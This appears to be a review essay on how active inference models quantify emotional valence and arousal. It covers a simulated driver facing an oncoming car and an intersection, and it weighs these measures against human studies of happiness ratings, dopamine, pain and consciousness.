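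arousal = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is the binary entropy function, which peaks at ln 2 (0.69 nats) when the chance of a crash is 50%. It rises steeply at first, so a 1% chance already produces 8% of the maximum.

The factor of one half on the right-hand side of the printed formula is probably a misprint. It would lower the maximum to 0.35 nats, but the same line gives the range as 0 to ln 2, and the text calls the result the binary entropy function.

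The definition of p is also ambiguous. In the text, p is the chance that a collision happens at all, but the formula could mean an average over all the predicted moments. With an average, a crash certain to happen halfway through the plan could give a p of about 0.5, and so maximum arousal, if the predicted cars stayed in contact afterwards.

### An oncoming car and an intersection

The researchers ran 128 simulations of each of two scenarios. The other driver obeyed the rules in half of the simulations and broke them in the rest.

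In the first scenario, two cars approach each other in opposite lanes at 40 miles per hour, starting 200 metres apart. When the other car stayed in its lane, the driver's arousal rose a little, peaked at about 1.4 seconds and then fell, because any swerve would soon come too late to affect the driver. Things were going better than the driver had predicted, so its valence became positive and peaked at about 4.2 seconds.

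When the other car began to cross the line at 0.8 seconds, the driver stopped trusting it to follow the rules. Arousal rose and valence grew more negative. At 3.4 seconds the driver braked and swerved left, but arousal kept rising until 3.8 seconds because the other car's path was still uncertain. At 4.6 seconds the driver found that its first manoeuvre wasn't enough and changed its plan again, and arousal dropped at once. The driver's state moved from anger to relaxation on the map of valence and arousal.

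In the second scenario, the simulated driver had priority at an intersection. It started 65 metres away at 10 metres per second, slightly ahead of the other car. When the other car braked after 2 seconds, as the give-way sign required, the driver's arousal stayed negligible. Its valence stayed neutral because it had expected the other car to yield.

When the other car kept going, the driver began to lose trust after 3 seconds. Arousal rose and valence fell until the driver gave up its priority and braked at 5 seconds. Its emotion went from anger to sadness and then to relaxation. According to a figure caption, the other driver falsely signals that it will yield, but the scenario description includes no signal. If there was one, the driver was reacting angrily to deception as well as to a broken rule.

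Some of these runs ended in a collision, though the paper doesn't report how many. In the published example, the driver braked at 5.2 seconds, too late to stop. Its arousal fell before the impact because it had become certain of crashing. Its valence rose because braking had turned an expected high-speed crash into a low-speed one, but it rose later and less than in the run without a crash. The driver's final state is labelled "depression" on the map.

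### How closely the emotions match people's

The paper compares these results with earlier research in which drivers became angry when others broke the rules, and with a study in which other road users' behaviour strongly predicted drivers' emotions. The results agree with this research only on which emotion appears in which situation. The researchers acknowledge that they compared none of the simulated signals with human data, so there is no evidence that people's feelings peak at 3.8 seconds or fade within a second. They suggest using recordings in which software or observers judged drivers' emotions, but drivers' own ratings would better test how strong those emotions were.

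The model's driving has more support than its emotions. Schumann and colleagues found that the 2025 model matched typical human response times to an oncoming car, about 3.5 to 4 seconds after the car began to cross the line. This isn't evidence for the emotions, because they don't affect behaviour in this simulation or in the search task.

### The scale of the driver's preferences

*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* uses the map only to name emotions and doesn't define intensity. If we measured intensity by the size of valence, it would depend on the numbers that represent the driver's preferences. The next table uses the settings of the 2025 model. The first and third rows are derived from the spread of the preferred speeds and accelerations, and the other rows are penalties taken directly from the model.

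| Outcome at one predicted step | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| Standing still when the driver wants to go 10 m/s | 200 |
| Driving on a lane line or in an opposing lane | 1,000 |
| Braking at 8 m/s² | 3,200 |
| Colliding at a relative speed of 10 m/s | 10,000 |
| Leaving the road | 15,000 |

This driver's penalty for touching a lane line is a hundred times the 10-nat gap between food and a shock for Hesp and colleagues' rat. Leaving the road carries a larger penalty than a crash, and hard braking carries almost a third of the crash penalty. The researchers weren't making claims about feelings, and these penalties would be strange if read that way. Of the 26 main parameters, they took twelve from earlier work and tuned thirteen by hand so that the model drove like a person.

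The driver's behaviour doesn't determine the overall scale of its valence either. Multiplying every log preference by ten would leave the ranking of plans almost unchanged, because the only other term in G is the value of information, and removing that term made no meaningful difference to the 2025 results. If the modeller also made evidence against a plan build up at a tenth of the rate, the driver would replan at the same moments and drive in practically the same way, but its valence would be ten times as large.

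The researchers suggest that a later version could lower the penalty for collisions when valence is negative, since angry drivers take more risks. The lower penalty would also weaken later emotions. If anger halved the penalty, the next crash the driver foresaw would produce half as much negative valence.

If intensity is measured as distance from the map's origin, it also depends on the scale of valence. With a valence of −100 and the highest possible arousal, the distance is 100.002, so arousal adds almost nothing. The published map, like the one for the search task, includes states below neutral arousal, so it must have used a shifted scale.

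### Arousal when a crash is certain

Simulated arousal falls to zero just before a crash, which seems wrong for a measure of intensity. The paper calls the drop "seemingly counterintuitive" and explains that the model represents only whether a collision will happen, while a person would still be uncertain about injury or death.

For stress, though, people can react much as the formula predicts. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), 45 people predicted whether there was a snake under a rock. Every snake came with a painful electric shock to the hand, and the odds changed every few dozen trials. People reported the most stress when they thought the next shock had a 50% chance, which is when they were most uncertain about it. Their pupil size and skin conductance at the start of a trial also peaked near 50%.

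But the participants knew what the shock would feel like and couldn't avoid it, so once they were certain whether it was coming, they had little left to wonder about. Their stress also rose with the number of shocks they had just received, so it didn't depend on uncertainty alone. And stress is only part of how strongly someone feels. A person who becomes certain of a disaster might be less tense but more despairing.

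Valence in this model can't represent the despair of a driver who expects an unavoidable crash. Once five plans in a row have predicted the same crash, valence and arousal are both zero. The paper gives a milder example of a driver who expected a clear road but is stuck in a traffic jam. The model gives the jam neutral valence because it is so predictable, though a real driver might be miserable throughout. The researchers propose adding expectations over longer timescales.

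The evidence signal that already triggers the driver's new plans would stay high for as long as a traffic jam lasted. At each step, this signal is the gap between the best possible value and the value of the current plan. If the driver wanted to go 10 metres per second, the gap would be at least 200 nats for every predicted step at a standstill. The gap affects what the driver does, and it is zero when everything is as the driver prefers. However, it measures only how bad things are, not how good, and its scale is as arbitrary as that of valence.

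### The choice of question sets the ceiling

The driver's arousal couldn't exceed ln 2 even if it had a million samples and planned an hour ahead. The limit is this low only because the modellers chose a question with two possible answers.

Suppose the driver also distinguished three kinds of crash, causing damage, injury or death, and considered them equally likely.

| Chance of a crash | Arousal with two outcomes | Arousal with four outcomes |
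|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.10 |

The ceiling on arousal doubles to ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and a driver that is certain to crash is more aroused than the original driver could ever be. This would correct the odd drop in arousal before impact without changing how the car drives. Asking a separate question about each of two other cars would also double the ceiling, if the two risks were independent.

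Even with more possible outcomes, arousal would not reflect how serious they are. A driver that considered it equally likely that it would scratch a bumper, a door, a mirror or nothing would have an arousal of 1.39 nats, the same as a driver that considered damage, injury, death and no harm equally likely.

The rejected measure, entropy over positions and speeds, has no upper limit. The researchers replaced it because it responded to the wrong cars, and limiting arousal was a side effect. Measuring only uncertainty about collisions also keeps irrelevant unknowns, like the unseen coins, from raising arousal. But the theory doesn't determine which uncertainties matter, so the modeller has to decide, and that decision determines how aroused the agent can get.

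## Evidence linking the model quantities to felt strength

Only data from people can show whether any quantity in these models tracks the strength of a feeling. Researchers have compared policy precision with brain activity, and prediction errors (the differences between what people received and expected) with ratings of happiness. The ratings are more relevant to felt strength than brain activity is, although they mostly record how pleasant a feeling is rather than how strong.

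### Midbrain activity and precision

*The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people decided how long to hold out for more money. Each game began with an offer of about 12 or 32 pence. On every turn, players could accept the offer or wait, and waiting could bring 80 pence or lose the offer. They had practised for an hour, so they knew the odds.

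One study fitted an active inference model to the choices of 24 people and calculated each person's precision turn by turn. Higher precision went with more activity in the midbrain, which contains about 90% of the cells that send dopamine to the rest of the brain. In one of the two midbrain areas, this relationship remained when the analysis included expected value and the current offer.

This links the midbrain to the level of precision, whereas affective charge is a change in precision. The researchers looked for activity that followed such changes but found none that remained significant after correcting for the number of places they had searched. They could have missed a real signal, since the sample was small and the scanner took about three seconds per image. They also set precision to zero in their analysis once a player had accepted an offer or lost it, so they couldn't measure how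 far confidence fell when an offer disappeared.

Precision has a ceiling in this version of the model:

precision = α / (1 + expected divergence from the desired outcome)

The divergence can't be negative, so precision can't exceed α. Schwartenbeck and colleagues estimated α for each person, and the values ranged from 6.7 to 34.2. People with a higher α tended to wait longer for the 80 pence (a correlation of 0.45), which could reflect patience as easily as strong feelings. Multiplying every precision by ten would leave its correlation with midbrain activity unchanged, so the brain data don't help to fix the scale either.

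Entropy also predicted brain activity. When the model gave waiting and accepting similar probabilities, activity rose in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions that often respond to conflict and uncertainty. But this was entropy over two actions, while Pattisapu and colleagues define arousal as entropy over hidden states. The paper reports no ratings of arousal or any other feeling, so neither result shows that precision or entropy tracks how strongly people feel.

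### Happiness after wins and losses

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had people gamble for money and repeatedly report how happy they were. In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 50 people. On each of 150 trials, participants chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three trials, they rated their happiness on a line from "very unhappy" to "very happy".

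The model predicts happiness from three quantities:

happiness = baseline + w₁ × certain rewards + w₂ × expected values + w₃ × prediction errors

Each quantity is a running total in which older trials count for less. Suppose someone turns down a guaranteed €0.15 for a gamble that pays €0 or €0.40. The gamble's expected value is €0.20, so the prediction error is +€0.20 if they win and −€0.20 if they lose.

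In the original experiment, the model explained on average 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. Prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values, so a gamble that pays nothing should lower happiness even though the person loses no money, because the prediction error outweighs the pleasure of having had a chance to win. Rutledge and colleagues replicated the results with 18,420 people and found that happiness depended on recent expected values and prediction errors, not on current earnings. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues later confirmed most of the original results.

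The prediction error here is close to Pattisapu and colleagues' valence, with money in place of log preferences. The experiments therefore give some support to that definition, but also suggest it is incomplete. A guaranteed €0.15 brings no surprise when it arrives, so its valence would be zero, yet guaranteed rewards have a positive weight in the happiness model. This might be because the offer itself was a pleasant surprise. An experimenter could test this by announcing all the offers in advance and seeing whether the guaranteed ones still made people happier.

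In the same task, people were clearly happier after doing better than expected, but this is harder to explain with affective charge. Winning and losing fit the policy "gamble" equally well, so if G stays fixed, the charge is zero after either outcome, as it is for a bonus that would have arrived whatever the agent did.

### Learning matters more than the size of the prize

Winning money and learning something useful often happen together. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the two by asking 75 people to bet on races between two cars. Players could see the prize for each car, which varied at random, but had to learn each car's chance of winning from the results. In a stable version the better car won 80% of the time, and in a volatile version the better car changed every 20 races.

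A race produces two kinds of prediction error. The probability error depends only on whether the car won and how likely that had seemed, while the reward error also depends on the size of the prize. Only the probability error helps a player choose better next time. The probability error also predicted happiness better than the reward error in both versions, by 399 and 240 points on the Bayesian information criterion, a score for comparing models on which a difference of 10 usually counts as very strong evidence. The best model combined the probability error with the estimated chance of winning and explained about 60% of the variation in happiness ratings.

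These results can also help choose between definitions of valence. The next table compares the probability error with Shah and Pashea's affective charge at a gain of 1. Joffily and Coricelli's valence would equal that charge if the previous race had been an even bet and changing one's beliefs added nothing to free energy.

| Expected chance of winning | Result | Probability error | Shah and Pashea's charge |
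|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Win | +0.2 | +0.47 |
| 20% | Win | +0.8 | −0.92 |
| 80% | Loss | −0.8 | −0.92 |
| 20% | Loss | −0.2 | +0.47 |

People enjoy an unexpected win more than an expected one, and almost everyone in the experiment was happier after winning than after losing. The values in the last column contradict both findings, because they make a surprise win as unpleasant as a surprise loss and an expected loss as pleasant as an expected win. Shah and Pashea never claimed that their charge measures pleasure. Joffily and Coricelli's appeal to higher-level expectations might explain the surprise win, but nobody can test it until the model includes a higher level.

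Pattisapu and colleagues' definition does much better. If the agent has preferences only about winning, its valence is the probability error multiplied by D, the gap between the log preferences for winning and losing. If it has preferences about the number of points, its valence follows the reward error, which fitted the ratings less well. So a model could fit the ratings poorly because the modeller chose the wrong preferences, even if the definition is right.

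Affective charge might also predict happiness better here than in the gambling task, because each result can change which car a player plans to choose next. But neither study calculated it. Blain and Rutledge estimated what players had learned with a reinforcement learning model. The gambling task required no learning, and its happiness model took expected values and prediction errors directly from the gambles on offer. A proper comparison would fit an active inference agent to the same choices, calculate its charge after every race, and test whether charge predicts happiness better than the probability error does.

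Evidence from daily life is less precise. Blain and Rutledge cite research in which students' emotions followed the difference between their exam results and their predictions. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016) links mood to the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes, and notes that well-being varies with sports results and sunshine. These correlations don't establish what caused the moods. Films and music reliably change mood in the laboratory, but experimenters can't easily quantify how sad a film is, whereas they can control a sum of money exactly. However, the sums are small. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues' participants left with about €11 on average, so we can learn little about ecstasy or despair from their ratings.

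### What a happiness rating leaves out

Happiness and the intensity of a feeling can change in different ways. Suppose people rate their happiness on a line from 0 to 100, where 50 means no particular feeling. Someone whose rating falls from 80 to 50 has become much less happy, and their feeling has gone from fairly strong to almost none. If the rating then falls to 20, happiness has dropped by the same amount again, but the feeling is as strong as it was at 80. A model could therefore predict every rating and still require a separate account of intensity.

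Ratings of arousal wouldn't substitute for ratings of felt strength. In 2013, Kuppens and colleagues found that people tended to rate their arousal higher when a state was very pleasant or very unpleasant, but the relation was weak on average and varied greatly from person to person. An experiment on intensity would therefore have to ask people to rate the pleasantness, arousal and strength of their feelings separately.

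The rating line also has fixed ends, while the happiness equation has no limits. For example, if a person has a baseline of 0.5 on a line from 0 to 1, and their happiness rises by 0.5 for each euro of prediction error, an unexpected €1 takes them to the end of the line. An unexpected €3 gives a predicted happiness of 2.0, which they can't report. The experimenter set this limit, so a bounded rating doesn't show that the feeling is bounded. It doesn't show that the feeling is unbounded either, since someone might mark the end of the line because they couldn't feel any happier.

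Comparing people is harder still. Before fitting their models, Blain and Rutledge rescaled each person's ratings to have the same average and spread. If one person's ratings ranged from 45 to 55 and another's from 5 to 95, their rescaled ratings could be identical. This makes sense for studying what raises and lowers happiness, but it removes any information about whether the second person felt more strongly or just used more of the rating scale.

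Even the raw numbers partly reflect how people use the scale. *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors* reports that people without depression had baselines near the midpoint in earlier laboratory studies, perhaps because they centred their ratings there. But the baseline was also related to symptoms of depression people reported on other days, so it isn't arbitrary.

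### Pain and the precision of preferences

Pain researchers routinely ask people how strong a sensation is, which makes pain a better test of intensity than happiness. *Consciousness in active inference* (Deane, 2021) reviews evidence that the same injury can hurt more or less depending on what a person expects. Patients get considerably more relief from a painkiller when they know they are being treated with it. Seeing other people's pain ratings changes both how much a stimulus hurts and how strongly the skin responds to it.

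Deane explains this by the precision of a preference for a healthy body, which is different from policy precision. If preferences have the shape of a bell curve, the cost of being away from the preferred state is

cost = precision × distance² / 2

At a distance of 2 units from the preferred value, the penalty is 2 nats with a precision of 1 and 8 nats with a precision of 4. On this view, chronic pain comes from a very precise preference that no action can satisfy.

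This quantity is a better candidate for the intensity of lasting misery than the earlier ones. It is zero when the body is as the agent prefers, it doesn't depend on the units of distance, and it stays high even when the misery is completely predictable. It has no upper limit, but it can't fall below zero, so it measures only how bad a state is and not how intense a joy is. The painkiller studies show that expectations affect felt strength, but they don't show that this formula gives the right amount.

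Fatigue could provide a more direct test. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* (Krupnik, 2024) proposes it as an experimental case for studying how affective charge and a person's belief in their own abilities regulate the body. When someone runs for a bus, their muscles drift from their normal state and they feel increasingly tired. An experimenter could find a level of effort at which the drift stops, then ask for fatigue ratings every minute. A measure based on the rate of change would fall to zero, while one based on distance from the normal state would stay constant.

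### Wanting and liking

Even if affective charge does follow dopamine, a large charge might represent a strong urge rather than a strong pleasure. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that dopamine drives wanting more than liking. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop seeking food, but still show the facial reactions of pleasure when someone puts sugar in their mouths. People with an addiction can crave a drug intensely while getting little enjoyment from it.

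Schwartenbeck and colleagues' own discussion lends this objection some support. They suggest that precision fits well with wanting, because a cue becomes attractive when someone is confident that it leads to the outcome it signals. This would explain why precision affects what people pursue, but not how much they enjoy it once they have it.

Hesp and colleagues reply that affective charge is only one source of evidence from which an agent infers its valence. Signals from the body could be another. An agent could then have a high charge while reaching for a drug and still conclude, from how its body felt afterwards, that the experience was unpleasant.

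This reply protects their account of valence but makes affective charge a weaker measure of intensity. If bodily signals can override the charge, they can presumably also make a feeling stronger or weaker than the charge alone would suggest. The theory also becomes harder to test, because its supporters could attribute any mismatch between the charge and people's ratings to other evidence, unless they had specified beforehand what that evidence was and how much it counted.

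Dopamine has some connection with reported pleasure. Rutledge (2016) summarises experiments in which boosting dopamine made people take more risks for potential rewards and made them happier after small rewards. The first effect looks like wanting, but the second suggests that dopamine also affects how people feel. Dopamine doesn't seem to act as a gain that multiplies every feeling, though, since such a gain should have had its largest effect on large rewards.

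### From a report of feeling to experience

All this evidence depends on people who can say how they feel and almost certainly feel something. A simulated agent could have a quantity that matched human ratings perfectly without having any experience. Deane offers a theory that would connect such a quantity to experience.

Deane argues that an agent's estimate of the precision of its own action model makes information matter to it. A noise in the dark matters to a person walking home because it affects how confident they can be of getting there safely. In humans the estimate covers many levels, from controlling a single movement to expecting to cope with life in general. Deane calls this evaluation "subjective valuation" and claims that it is the basis of conscious experience, with good and bad feeling as its most fundamental part.

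Deane's main evidence comes from people who took high doses of psychedelics. Some report that their sense of self disappeared completely while they remained vividly conscious, often in bliss or terror. Deane concludes that feeling can survive without the ordinary self. He suggests that the drugs make the results of a person's actions so unpredictable that the brain stops treating itself as their cause. When preferences lose their precision too, the person has nothing left to be dissatisfied about, which would explain the bliss.

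If this is right, policy precision can't measure the strength of a feeling, because some of the most extreme experiences would occur when people had lost all confidence in their own control. In *Losing Ourselves*, Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020) also attribute depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves, to an inferred loss of control. Deane describes people with the condition as seeing a flat world that no longer prompts them to act. The same kind of loss would then accompany both ecstasy and flatness, so something else, such as the precision of preferences, would have to account for the difference.

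Deane also uses the theory to judge which animals are conscious. He looks for brains that predict the sensory effects of their own movements and use those predictions for planning, as bats do when they compare their calls with the returning echoes. He thinks a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, is probably not conscious. When hungry, it moves faster and searches at random, while hungry rodents, ants and bees return to places where they found food before.

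The theory would exclude most of the simulated agents. Joffily and Coricelli's learner has no plans whose precision it could estimate, and the agent in *Simulating Emotions* only names emotions from cues it receives. Hesp and colleagues' simulated rat comes closest, because it estimates its own precision and uses a second level to carry that confidence from one trial to the next. It also remembers where the food was, so it passes the behavioural test that the nematode fails. But the rat consists of a few probability tables, with no body to regulate and no movements whose effects it must predict. Deane doesn't specify how many levels are enough, or whether an agent needs a body.

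One could accept that such a small program has a faint experience, or treat the tests as useful only for animals, in which planning comes with many other features that might matter for consciousness. The second response seems more plausible, but it means that estimating precision isn't sufficient for consciousness.

The rat's plausible behaviour doesn't show whether it feels anything. A second program could check the cue, take the shortcut and become cautious after a shock just as the rat does, but by looking up each situation in a complete list of actions, without estimating anything. If Deane is right, the two programs could differ in whether they feel anything, even though they behave identically. Inspecting the code would show which one estimates its precision, but this is evidence of experience only for someone who already accepts the theory.

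Support for the theory therefore has to come from humans, and Deane's human evidence is open to other explanations. Jiang and Luo hold that prediction-error calculations can guide behaviour unconsciously, and that a person feels an emotion only when they relate the situation to a concept of themselves. The rat has no such concept, so on their account it would feel nothing. But relating a situation to a self-concept is also a calculation, and they give no data to show why it should be felt when other calculations are not.
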